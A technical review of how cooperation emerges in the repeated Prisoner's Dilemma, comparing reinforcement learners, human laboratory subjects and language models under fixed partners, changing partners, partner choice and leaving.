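| Wolfe and Plotkin | Everyone plays everyone | After a whole repeated game | Defection with equal learning rates, generous Tit-for-Tat with unequal ones |

The populations did better when agents kept the same partner throughout a game but changed partners between updates. Repeated moves with the same partner create the threat of retaliation, while repeated updates with the same partner only narrow what an agent can learn from. All five settings keep partners together for a whole game, so they don't show what learners would do if their partners changed after every move.

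### Two versions of one game in Melting Pot

An older benchmark, *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to that case. It includes a "repeated" Prisoner's Dilemma for two players and an "arena" version for eight. In both, players walk around a map and collect green resources (cooperation) or red ones (defection). When one player hits another with a beam, the two play a game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The more green a player has collected relative to red, the more its move counts as cooperation.

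| | Repeated | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Players in an episode | 2 | 8 |
| Who meets whom | Always the same two | Players choose whom to hit |
| Steps out of play after an encounter | 5 | 50 |
| Agents trained together | 5, of which two play in each episode | 8, all of which play in each episode |

Even in the two-player version, each training episode draws two of five agents, so partners stay together for a whole episode and then change, much as in Merrill and McAvoy's rematched populations.

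The time out of play greatly weakens retaliation in the arena. All agents had a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so 50 steps reduce the weight of a later reward to 0.61. If a player then met each of the seven others with equal probability, the effective discount factor for the next meeting with the same one would be at most 0.18. Permanent retaliation by the victim deters defection in this game only if that factor is at least 1/2. In the two-player version, trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode, and an episode lasts about 2,000 steps on average. The next encounter is then at most about 40 steps away and has a weight of 0.67 or more, which is enough. (These are original calculations, and they treat every move as full cooperation or full defection.)

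It is less clear whether arena players can recognise one another. Agapiou and colleagues state that players look identical in the arena version of another game, Pure Coordination, but don't say this about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one of its tests, six trained agents share the map with two scripted defectors, and the recommended strategy is to defect only against players that have defected before, which would be impossible if all the players looked the same.

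After a single defection, some scripted players in the arena retaliate against every later partner, not only the one who defected, as in contagious punishment.

Agapiou and colleagues tested three standard learning methods and also trained some agents on the group's average reward instead of their own. The agents trained on the average reward did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The benchmark's scores don't show whether the larger group made cooperation harder. Each score is scaled between the results of a random agent and those of an agent trained specifically for that test, so equal scores in the two versions need not mean equal cooperation. The arena also differs in more than the number of players, since they can seek out or avoid particular partners, and green resources may run out when many of them try to cooperate at once.

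## Fixed and changing partners in people and language models

People come to an experiment knowing that someone they cheat may retaliate, and the experimenter can tell them who will play whom. Laboratory studies therefore show how pairing affects players who don't have to discover retaliation during the experiment. They also cover a case missing from the work on trained learners above, in which partners change after every move.

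### Fixed partners and strangers

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) had students at the University of Pittsburgh play a Prisoner's Dilemma, usually in groups of 14. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the other player earned nothing. This is the donation game with b = 20 and c = 10, plus 10 cents per player each round. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9.

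In some sessions, participants kept the same partner until the game ended and then moved on to a new one. In others, the computer rematched everyone at random after every round. An experimenter read the pairing rule aloud beforehand, and participants never learned whom they were playing.

In the opening round, 48 per cent of people with fixed partners and 43 per cent of people with changing partners cooperated, which is not a significant difference. Over whole sessions, which averaged about 100 rounds, the cooperation rate was 54.9 per cent with fixed partners and 7.5 per cent with changing partners. Cooperation in fixed pairs rose from 46 per cent in the first half of a session to 63 per cent in the second, while among people with changing partners it fell from 10.5 to 4.5 per cent.

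People knew the pairing rule from the start but learned its consequences by playing. After that, announcing a new rule was enough to change how they played. In four sessions, Duffy and Ochs switched the rule midway without advance warning. Groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs largely stopped as soon as random rematching began, and groups that had learned to defect against changing partners cooperated much more as soon as they had fixed ones. An independent learner could not adjust this quickly unless its state included the pairing rule and it had already trained under both rules.

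Most of the people who defected against strangers said they would cooperate if enough others did. In three further sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked 42 participants how many of the 13 others in their group would have to cooperate in a single round before they would too. Fourteen said they would never cooperate, and the other 28 required eight cooperators on average. All 42 then played with random rematching and cooperated only 4.3 per cent of the time, so hardly anyone ever had enough cooperators in their group to meet their condition.

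### When strangers do cooperate

*Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future* (Camera and Casari, 2009) found far more cooperation under random rematching. Students at Purdue University played in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.95, b of 20 and c of only 5. They could not recognise one another or see what happened in the other pair, yet they cooperated 59.5 per cent of the time. The rate rose from 55 per cent in the first two games to 67 per cent in the last two. Groups of 14, which played only one game, cooperated 23.6 per cent of the time.

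*Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models* (Erev and Roth, 2007) describes a third experiment, by Danieli, in which groups of four played 300 rounds. In the last 50 rounds, people with a fixed partner cooperated 65 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for people who changed partners after every round. Danieli's game was much less favourable to cooperation, with b = 11 and c = 9.

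The table compares the ratio b/c in each game with the smallest ratio at which retaliation by the victim alone would deter defection under random rematching. The minimum comes from the earlier formula for the effective discount factor, with the continuation probability as γ. It applies even to anonymous players if everyone copies the last move they saw. (These comparisons are original calculations.)

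| Experiment | Group size | b/c | Smallest b/c that deters | Cooperation, fixed pairs | Cooperation, random rematching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Ochs | 14 | 2 | 2.4 | 54.9% | 7.5% |
| Duffy and Ochs | 6 | 2 | 1.6 | 50.5% | 14.9% |
| Danieli, last 50 rounds | 4 | 1.2 | about 1 | 65% | 15% |
| Camera and Casari | 14 | 4 | 1.7 | not tested | 23.6% |
| Camera and Casari | 4 | 4 | 1.2 | not tested | 59.5% |

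Retaliation by the victim would be enough to deter defection in every row except the first, and Duffy and Ochs calculated that contagious punishment could sustain cooperation in that one. People still defected most of the time in every row except the last. Strangers seem to cooperate more when b/c is well above the minimum, but the evidence is only suggestive because there are just five results and the experiments also differ in other ways.

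The size of the incentive does not explain why fixed pairs do so much better. In Duffy and Ochs's game, the minimum ratio for a fixed pair is 1.1. The actual ratio was 1.8 times that, and people cooperated about half the time. In Camera and Casari's groups of 14, the ratio was 2.4 times the minimum, but people cooperated less than a quarter of the time. The reason may be that strangers have to rely on other people to pass the punishment on, and Camera and Casari suggest that participants may have doubted they would.

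### Names and fines

Camera and Casari also varied what members of each four-person group could see and do. They formed the 50 groups in each condition by regrouping 40 participants, so the groups were not fully independent.

| What participants could see or do | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| See the moves in their own games | 73.5% | 59.5% |
| See all moves in the group, without names | 70.5% | 58.6% |
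| See the moves in their own games and fine their partner | 84.5% | 74.2% |
| See all moves in the group, with an ID for each player | 87.0% | 81.5% |

Seeing everyone's moves made no difference when people couldn't tell who had made them. With IDs, people could retaliate against the person who had defected. After someone defected against them, they were at least 36 percentage points less likely to cooperate with that person at later meetings, but they largely ignored defections against others. When they could not identify anyone, a single defection made them about 46 percentage points less likely to cooperate with whoever they met next.

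The condition with IDs let people recognise a former partner and also see that person's full record. Recognition was probably more important, since participants mostly responded to how a partner had treated them personally. Duffy and Ochs tested showing people only their partner's previous move, which does not reveal whether a defection was exploitation or punishment. In groups of 14 with random rematching, people who saw this move cooperated 17.3 per cent of the time, which was not significantly more than the 7.5 per cent among those who did not.

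A player who imposed the fine lost 5 points, and the partner lost 10. In theory the fine should have had no effect, since a selfish player has no reason to give up points after the harm is done. Yet people who had cooperated with a defector imposed it 58 per cent of the time. Of those who did, 75.5 per cent cooperated in the next round, compared with 46.7 per cent of those who did not. A fine punishes the defector immediately, so the victim need not take revenge on the next partner. But part of the difference may come from the kind of person who chooses to impose a fine.

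The fines were expensive. With their cost deducted, groups achieved 65 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 60 per cent without fines and 82 per cent with IDs.

These figures describe an average participant. In *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012) later found that strategies varied widely between people and that grim trigger described individual play poorly. A group may therefore appear to punish permanently on average even though few of its members do.

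### Noisy payoffs

People, like learning algorithms, learn more slowly when rewards are noisy. In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth found that noisy payoffs substantially reduced people's ability to learn to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though players could see each other's past moves perfectly. When people instead faced a different opponent in each game, noisy payoffs led to more cooperation because they slowed its decline.

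Erev and Roth explain why a small delay in individual learning can have a large effect on a pair. If one partner is slow to learn to cooperate, the other gains less from cooperating and so learns more slowly too.

Noise thus narrows the difference between fixed and changing partners, because it shifts the results for both towards each other. A small difference after a short session does not show that pairing has no effect, because the participants may not have finished learning.

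### Telling language models that partners change

Language models also start with knowledge of the game from training on large amounts of human text. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tests whether five small open models respond to fixed and changing partners as people do. It compares them with the people in an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, where 92 people with fixed partners cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time and 96 people with changing partners cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time.

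The models played the same game for 100 rounds, with the payoffs from the first table in this report. Gao and Raffo called the moves "blue" and "yellow" and never mentioned the Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model to act as a human decision-maker with limited ability to work out the best strategy, to maximise its total points, and to answer with a single letter.

Gao and Raffo told the models whether the other player would stay the same in every round or change. They included the history of all earlier rounds in the instructions when the partner was fixed and left it out when partners changed.

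None of the models' cooperation fell nearly as much as people's did when partners changed. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both fixed and changing partners. Gemma 7B fell from 93 per cent with fixed partners to 88 per cent with changing ones, and Falcon 7B also stayed above 87 per cent in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated somewhat more with changing partners, and Phi Mini MoE rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

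Gao and Raffo appear to have run each model only once per condition. A five-point difference like Gemma's could easily arise by chance in 100 rounds. Phi's 22-point difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the rounds were independent, but with fixed partners each choice could depend on earlier ones.

The two conditions also differed in more than the pairing. With changing partners, the model lost its history each time and faced an opponent without memory, which could not retaliate. These differences, rather than what the model was told about partners, may explain Phi's increase. In the fixed condition, early defections stayed in the history and may have led to more defection.

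The missing history also makes the comparison with people less fair. Duffy and Ochs's participants hardly responded to the pairing rule in the first round and learned from experience to defect against strangers. A model that never sees what earlier strangers did cannot learn this way, so the fairer comparison is with people's cooperation rate in the first round.

Still, because the opponent had no memory, defecting was better by exactly one point in every round. Qwen earned 300 points over 100 rounds with changing partners, which means that both it and its opponent cooperated every time. It would have earned 400 by always defecting. These models probably had a strong tendency to cooperate that the instruction about changing partners did little to alter.

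A clearer test would show the model its whole history in both conditions, with a label for each opponent, and give all opponents a memory. The experimenter could then vary the actual pairing separately from what the model is told about it, and repeat each combination many times.

### Shortening the game

Other studies kept the partner the same and varied the probability that the match would continue. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from Google and OpenAI in tournaments against classic strategies such as Tit-for-Tat and grim trigger. Before each move, a model received the payoffs (the same as in Melting Pot), the history of the current match and the probability that the match would end after that round. It then gave its reasons and chose a move.

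| Chance that the match ends after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, cooperation | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini, cooperation | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Here too, permanent retaliation deters defection only if the continuation probability is at least 1/2. It was 0.9 and 0.75 in the first two tournaments but 0.25 in the third, where the threat was too weak and Gemini stopped cooperating. GPT-4o mini cooperated even more.

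Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and successful strategies multiplied between its five phases, so the models met different opponents in different tournaments. But the difference in opponents cannot explain Gemini's collapse. When a match has a 0.75 probability of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a model makes before seeing what its opponent does. Gemini must therefore have defected on almost all of its opening moves. GPT-4o mini's 96 per cent comes from only the first two phases, because it had died out by the third.

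Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated an experiment by Pedro Dal Bó with six models in place of people. They told the models that a pair would stay together until a roll of the dice ended the match, that the two would never meet again, and that their choices could not affect how later partners behaved. The table shows how often people and models cooperated.

| Continuation probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
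|---|---|---|---|
| People in Dal Bó's experiment | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

In this game, permanent retaliation can deter defection only if the continuation probability is at least 0.54 (an original calculation). People cooperated more each time the probability increased. No model cooperated noticeably more at 0.75 than at 0.5, although only 0.75 is high enough for retaliation to deter defection. On average the models cooperated 38 per cent of the time at both probabilities, but one nearly always cooperated and two almost never did.

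Wording affected some models more than the actual length of the game did. When Zheng and colleagues described a match as lasting exactly one round, rather than as having a continuation probability of 0, which means the same thing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation fell from 100 to 37.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 62.5 to 25 per cent. Each figure is based on 32 decisions.

Behaviour can also change between versions of one model family. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, when a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the older Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these results would need new tests before being applied to later models.

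### Why a shorter game differs from a change of partner

In Duffy and Ochs's groups of 14, a player had a 41 per cent chance of meeting the same partner again before the game ended. A fixed pair with a continuation probability of 0.41 would have the same chance, so a victim's threat to retaliate would be equally weak. But the fixed pair would play an average of only 1.7 rounds, compared with ten for members of the group. In the extra rounds, other people can pass on the punishment or respond to a defector's reputation, and everyone can learn how strangers behave.

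A shorter game and a change of partner also require different reasoning. A model told that the game will probably end now can apply the familiar advice to defect in a one-round game, but a model told that its partner will change has to work out that the game will continue, possibly with someone other than the partner it harms. Gemini's sharp response to a shorter game therefore does not show that it would cooperate less with changing partners, and the five models that cooperated with changing partners might still have defected if Gao and Raffo had told them that the game was about to end.

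## Pairing that depends on past conduct

When pairing depends on past conduct, a defector can lose partners, either because others see its record and avoid it or because they leave after a bad experience with it. In Duffy and Ochs's experiment, by contrast, a student who cheated a stranger still had a partner every round, because the computer assigned a new one.

The freedom to leave also helps defectors, who can walk away before their victims retaliate. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) weighed the two effects using evolutionary simulations in *Repeated games with partner choice*. They found substantially more cooperation when individuals could leave, partly because similar individuals ended up together more often than under random pairing.

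### Choosing a partner by its record

Anastassacos and colleagues studied 20 Q-learners. Every round, each agent sees everyone's latest move and then picks a partner. The payoffs were the same as in the first table of this report (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). Agents get no reward for the pick itself, so they have to learn whom to pick from the payoffs of the games that follow. Several agents may pick the same partner, so popular agents play more games.

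The populations went through four phases. The episode numbers are approximate.

| Episodes | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | To defect against everyone |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | To pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly in order to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | To defect against exploiters and cooperate with cooperators |
| From 15,000 | To cooperate in a large majority of games, with most agents playing Tit-for-Tat |

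Under random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered.

Agents first learn to pick cooperative partners, because this benefits even a defector, which earns 4 points from a cooperator and only 1 from another defector. Until they learn this, a defector is as likely to find partners as a cooperator, so cooperating brings no later reward. Once agents compete for cooperative partners, a cooperator gets more games, and cooperating can start to be rewarded. By episode 10,000, about 90 per cent of the agents picked had cooperated in their last game.

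A rough calculation indicates how strong this incentive is. Suppose that everyone else cooperates unconditionally and picks only agents whose latest move was cooperation. A cooperator then plays about two games a round, one with the partner it picks and one with an agent that picks it, and earns 6 points. A permanent defector earns 4 points from the partner it picks, and nobody picks it. If the others play Tit-for-Tat instead, the defector's own pick also defects, and it earns only 1 point. (These figures are original.)

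As with other public records, punishment begins in the next round regardless of population size. Credit assignment is also easier because fewer unrelated games come between the defection and the loss.

However, exclusion punishes an agent only if the games it misses are worth more than the 0 points it earns by not playing. If every payoff were 2 points lower, the Prisoner's Dilemma itself would be unchanged, but the permanent defector among unconditional cooperators would earn 2 points a round, the same as a cooperator. Because agents no longer play equally often, adding a constant to every payoff can change whether exclusion deters defection.

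#### The cost of punishing

Here too, an agent that retaliates damages its own record, because the others see only its latest move and not the reason for it, so fewer of them pick it in the next round. By the same rough calculation, an agent that defects against a defector gains 1 point but may miss a game worth 3.

Unconditional cooperators avoid this loss but still benefit when Tit-for-Tat players make defection less profitable. Anastassacos and colleagues found that unconditional cooperators earned the most during the third phase, when inequality was also greatest. Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy even though it earned less.

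When agents explored more by making random moves more often, the populations passed through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative. When agents explored too little, the populations failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### What the chooser has to know

The networks that agents use to pick partners may have used the public list of everyone's latest move to do more than assess conduct. The list has a fixed place for each agent, so a network can also learn to favour particular individuals. Son and colleagues avoided this in their own experiments by having the network score one candidate at a time.

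In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) removed the public list. Their agents played the same game and picked partners in the same way, but each remembered only the last move every other agent had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. It rose above 40 per cent when the agent picked as a partner also updated its picking policy after the game, but exploitation remained common.

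Direct experience fails here because it helps only when an agent meets the same partner again. In a population of 30, a victim can stop picking the agent that exploited it, but the other 28 agents don't know about the defection. The defector can pick any of them, and they cannot refuse. Those that have never played the defector have no reason to treat it differently from anyone else.

Leung and colleagues changed the outcome with a little more information. They had one randomly chosen agent watch each game and remember both moves. With 30 agents, each received about two extra observations per round, and after about 17,000 episodes more than 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. With 50 agents the figure was about 85 per cent, and a second observer per game raised it above 90 per cent.

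The observations also led agents to pick more partners, an average of 4.26 different ones per episode compared with 1.5 when agents relied on their own experience. An agent that knows only a few others tends to return to them, and does badly if one of them changes its strategy, because it cannot identify other cooperators that may be available.

### Leaving a bad partner

Agents may be able to leave a partner but not choose the next one. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied this case with 20 Q-learners that played 20 rounds per episode. Exploiting a cooperator earned 5 points, and the other payoffs were 3, 1 and 0 as before. Before each round, either member of a pair could end the partnership. Both then joined a pool of agents that were paired at random.

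Under this rule every agent plays in every round, so losing a partner punishes a defector only if its next partner is worse.

When matched at random, these learners soon defected. When they could leave their partners, they also defected at first, but within a few thousand episodes many had learned Out-for-Tat, the rule of staying with cooperators and leaving defectors. Others learned to stay whatever their partner did. Cooperation spread later, and mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection after about 20,000 episodes. At 100,000 episodes, nearly 80 per cent of agents cooperated, and the share levelled off at around 85 per cent in runs of 200,000. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave nearly the same results.

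Leung and Turrini explain why agents learn Out-for-Tat more easily than Tit-for-Tat. Staying with a cooperator benefits an agent whether it wants to cooperate or exploit. An agent loses nothing by leaving a defector, whereas defecting in retaliation can end a relationship that might have become beneficial. Agents can therefore learn to sort partners before they learn to cooperate, as Anastassacos and colleagues' agents learned to pick good partners first.

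As partnerships became more stable, the share of agents switching partners each round fell from about 45 per cent to 20 per cent. Permanent defectors made most of the later decisions to leave. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat on every agent, more than 80 per cent cooperated by the end. Letting agents learn when to leave therefore did little harm to cooperation in the long run.

But leaving did not erase an agent's record, because a new partner could see the agent's latest move, even though the agent had made it against somebody else. If an agent defected and then left its victim, its next partner could respond to that defection by defecting or leaving.

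### When nothing is known about a new partner

In *Defection at First Sight*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this last piece of public information. They kept the 20 agents, the 20 rounds per episode and the payoffs, but two agents that met had no information about each other's past. If the pool contained only the two agents that had just separated, the computer paired them again, but neither had a record of what the other had done.

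Each agent had one policy for the first game with a partner and another for all later games with that partner. In the later games it could respond to the partner's previous move. After every game, including the first, it could stay or leave.

This seems to make exploitation easy. If agents cooperate with every stranger, one agent could defect, leave before its partner retaliates, and defect against the next stranger. It would earn 5 points each round, compared with 3 for lasting cooperation.

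The learners prevented this by defecting in their first game with any new partner. Many then stayed together and cooperated in later games. Researchers call the initial defection a hazing period. A defector can still leave the partner it has exploited, but it has to go through hazing again with the next one.

If both agents cooperate from their second game on, an agent that defects against an established partner gets 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the partnership then ends, the agent gets 1 point instead of 3 in the first game with its next partner, a loss of 2. One round of hazing therefore only cancels the gain if the agent values both rounds equally, and fails to deter defection if γ is below 1. This original calculation agrees with a theoretical finding that Russell and colleagues cite. With these payoffs, one round of hazing cannot support a cooperative equilibrium if two agents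 simply restart their relationship after a deviation.

In general, a single round of hazing deters defection if

T − R < γ(R − P).

This is the same condition as for win-stay-lose-shift in a fixed pair, since in both cases the defector is punished by one round of mutual defection. With the payoffs used by Anastassacos and colleagues, the gain is 1 and the loss is 2, so any γ above 1/2 is enough. Here a stranger who doesn't know about the original defection punishes the defector, so the victim doesn't have to.

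In a population, an agent that leaves its partner loses more than it would from one round of hazing. Agents that have found a cooperative partner tend to stay with it, so defectors are overrepresented in the pool, and an agent that returns to the pool may need several attempts to find another cooperator. By episode 5 million in the run that Russell and colleagues examined closely, all the cooperative agents had paired up with one another, and the defectors could exploit only other defectors.

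#### Getting past the first defection

Hazing also creates a problem for Tit-for-Tat. Both agents defect in the first game, so if both then play Tit-for-Tat, they keep defecting until one cooperates by chance. To avoid this, at least one has to overlook the first defection, as unconditional cooperators do. This may help explain why the final populations contained many unconditional cooperators alongside the Tit-for-Tat players.

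An unconditional cooperator that leaves after any defection would still lose a Tit-for-Tat partner, because that partner defects once more in the second game. If the cooperator stays, both cooperate from the third game on. It therefore helps if some agents stay after being exploited, although this also makes them easier for permanent defectors to exploit.

One of the first things the agents learned was to stay with their partner after the first game. A new partner would almost certainly defect, whereas the current one might cooperate in the second game. Some agents learned a more predatory rule. They exploited a partner that cooperated in the first game and then left it, but stayed with one that defected.

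#### A long training time

Cooperation took about a million episodes to stabilise. At 20 rounds per episode, that is 20 million games for each agent. After 5 million episodes, the cooperation rate was around 75 per cent, and about a quarter of the agents still switched partners in each round.

The agents did worse when they could learn separate policies for the first, second and later games. They mostly defected in the first two games and began to cooperate in the third. A defector loses 4 points over two rounds of hazing, twice what it gains by defecting, so the threat should have been stronger. Yet mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes.

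The extra round of hazing explains little of this decline, because in a pair that never separates it turns only one of the 20 rounds (5 per cent) from cooperation into defection. Russell and colleagues suggest that the greater variety of strategies and the frequent switching made it harder for agents to tell which behaviour would lead to a lasting partnership. An incentive can therefore become harder for agents to learn even as it gets stronger.

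The table summarizes the experiments. The measures in the last column differ slightly, as some count cooperative moves and others count games in which both agents cooperated.

| Study | Choice | Information about a possible or new partner | Episodes until cooperation stabilised | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Pick a partner | Its latest move against anyone | About 15,000 | Large majority |
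| Leung and colleagues, no observers | Pick a partner | Its last move against oneself | Never | Below 20% |
| Leung and colleagues, one observer per game | Pick a partner | Its last move that the agent saw | About 17,000 | Over 90% |
| Leung and Turrini | Stay or leave | Its latest move against anyone | 100,000 to 200,000 | About 85% |
| Russell and colleagues | Stay or leave | None | About 1 million | About 75% |

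The studies also used different learning methods and exploration rules, so differences in training time do not measure the value of information alone. In the last two studies, which are the most similar, agents trained five to ten times as much without the record.

The comparison also shows that agents can cooperate without records if they can form lasting pairs and treat strangers badly. Cooperation failed when agents picked a new partner every round and relied on their own experience. In the hazing experiment, agents knew even less about strangers, but they cooperated because they stood to lose a valuable established partner.

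### Why Tit-for-Tat appears

These populations contained many Tit-for-Tat players, even though Geng and colleagues found that Tit-for-Tat is not an equilibrium between two learners that remember the previous round. Tit-for-Tat was common partly because the agents had few alternatives. They saw their partner's previous move but not their own, which left only four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner, or do the opposite. Grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift require an agent to know its own previous move, so any agent that responded sensibly to its partner had to look like a Tit-for-Tat player.

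The option to leave also gives agents a reason to treat cooperators and defectors differently, which a fixed Tit-for-Tat partner does not. If an agent's partner has just cooperated and is likely to do so again, defecting would put a valuable partnership at risk. If the partner has just defected and will probably go on defecting, the agent expects to leave soon anyway, so cooperating once more would lose it a point without preserving anything. Copying the partner's last move can therefore be the best response in both cases, at least while the population contains some permanent defectors.

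This reasoning fits the hazing experiment best, because a defection there leaves no record once the agents separate. It is weaker when future partners can see an agent's latest move, because retaliating then damages the agent's record. It hardly applies to the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues. Defecting there gained an agent the same amount whatever its partner did, as in the donation game, so an agent protecting its record had as much reason to cooperate with a defector as with a cooperator.

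The success of Tit-for-Tat in that experiment may instead reflect the order in which agents learned. They adopted it while defectors were common. Once most agents cooperated, they seldom met a recent defector and so had little new experience from which to learn that retaliation cost them later games. A policy can survive for a long time in a state that an agent rarely visits. (This explanation is original, and none of the experiments tested it directly.)

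### Pairing without retaliation

In the experiments so far, defectors lost partners and also faced retaliation, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Russell and colleagues separated the two in their policy-gradient analysis by using agents that cannot retaliate. Each agent cooperates with the same probability throughout an episode, whatever its partner has done, and updates that probability with REINFORCE only after the episode ends.

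Cooperating gives the partner b, while defecting earns the agent c. When agents cannot respond to each other and the pairing rule is fixed in advance, an agent's move affects neither whom it meets next nor how that partner behaves. This is true whether partners always stay together or always switch. An agent that cooperates therefore gives up c in every round and gets nothing in return, so the whole population learns to defect.

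#### The gain from keeping a good partner

The version of Out-for-Tat used here keeps a pair together only if both agents cooperated, which gives them a reason to cooperate. For an episode of two rounds, let y be the first partner's probability of cooperating, and let m and Var be the mean and variance of this probability across the population.

If the agent defects in the first round, it gets a new partner, which cooperates with average probability m. If it cooperates, it keeps its first partner with probability y and gets a new one with probability 1 − y. The expected cooperation rate of its second-round partner is then

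E[y × y + (1 − y)m] = E[y²] + m − m² = m + Var.

The last step follows because Var = E[y²] − m². Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the chance that the next partner cooperates by Var, which is worth b·Var to the agent, but it lowers the agent's first-round payoff by c. Cooperating in the second round lowers the payoff by another c and brings no benefit, because the episode then ends.

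REINFORCE adds up the effects of the moves in both rounds, so cooperation grows on average if

b·Var − 2c > 0.

Variance in cooperation rates matters because it makes a partner's past cooperation informative. If some agents cooperate often and others rarely, a partner that has just cooperated is probably one of the more cooperative ones. There is nothing to gain from keeping that partner if all agents cooperate at the same rate, since a new one would be just as good.

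Russell and colleagues' formula implies that cooperation can grow in a two-round episode only if b > 8c. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1/4, and even at that maximum, b/4 has to exceed 2c. They conclude that b > 4c is necessary, which is correct but less strict.

In their simulations, b was 3 and c was 0.1, so the variance must exceed 0.2/3, or about 0.067, for cooperation to grow. If the agents' cooperation rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083. The formula gives 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05, so cooperation grows. If the rates are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the variance is only about 0.021 and the formula gives about −0.14, so cooperation declines.

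#### Variance from noisy learning

The formula describes average learning. Individual updates are noisy, and the noise can itself create the variance that cooperation needs. In one set of simulations, Russell and colleagues started 1,000 agents with a variance of 0.05, below the threshold. Under Out-for-Tat, the population nevertheless split into one cluster that mostly cooperated and another that mostly defected. (The comparison with the threshold is original.)

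They also started a population in which every agent cooperated half the time, so the initial variance was zero. A cooperative cluster formed only when the learning rate was high enough, because larger updates made the agents differ more, which made good partners worth keeping. Here too, noise helped learners escape defection, as it did with small batches in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

The average dynamics never lead the whole population to full cooperation. Under Out-for-Tat, keeping a good partner is valuable only if the population also contains some bad ones. As agents become more alike, the variance falls, and so does the reward for keeping a good partner. In two-round episodes, a population of near-perfect cooperators would therefore start to drift back towards defection.

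#### Longer episodes

In a longer episode, an agent can keep a good partner for several rounds, so the benefit of cooperating extends beyond the next round. The final round, in which cooperating brings no later benefit, is also a smaller share of the episode. Russell and colleagues prove that if cooperation grows in two-round episodes, it also grows in longer ones from the same starting population.

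The table shows how far the condition relaxes when cooperation rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each entry is the value that b/c must exceed for an agent to learn to cooperate more. (These are original calculations from the paper's model.)

| Agent's current cooperation rate | Two rounds | Three rounds | Very long episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 24 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
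| 0.9 | 24 | 12.4 | 1.5 |

An agent that already cooperates most of the time gains the most from longer episodes, because one that usually defects would soon break up a good partnership.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the values used throughout this report, cooperation cannot grow in a two-round episode, whatever the starting population. In a very long episode with evenly spread cooperation rates, agents that cooperate at least about 78 per cent of the time learn to cooperate more, and the others learn to cooperate less. Partner selection without retaliation can therefore reinforce cooperation in agents that are already cooperative, but it does little to make defectors cooperate. These results describe only the first learning step, because the population changes as agents learn.

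#### Staying only with defectors

The opposite rule works equally well in a two-round episode. Under Reverse Out-for-Tat, a pair stays together only if both agents defected. An agent that defects is more likely to keep a bad partner, and the expected cooperation rate of its next partner falls to m − Var. An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner with the average rate m, so the difference is again Var.

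It therefore doesn't matter in this case whether the rule rewards cooperators with good partners or leaves defectors with bad ones. But real agents would have to be willing to follow the rule. Out-for-Tat suits both partners that stay, whereas a defector would normally want to leave another defector. The analysis imposes the rules and does not cover how agents would learn them.

A similar effect appears when agents imitate successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards. In the simulations in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks* (Russell, Nugent and Bara, 2026), cooperation settled at a higher level when links between cooperative agents strengthened than when all links stayed equal.

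### Combining partner choice with punishment

Losing partners and direct punishment can also work together. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) trained populations of five agents for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, an agent either picked a partner by its public reputation or got one at random. The pair then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could punish the other after every round.

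This punishment was separate from the moves in the game, so an agent could punish a defector without defecting itself. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation score by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1, while punishing a defector raised it by 2 and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3. An agent that punished a defector therefore became more attractive as a partner, unlike the Tit-for-Tat players in the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues.

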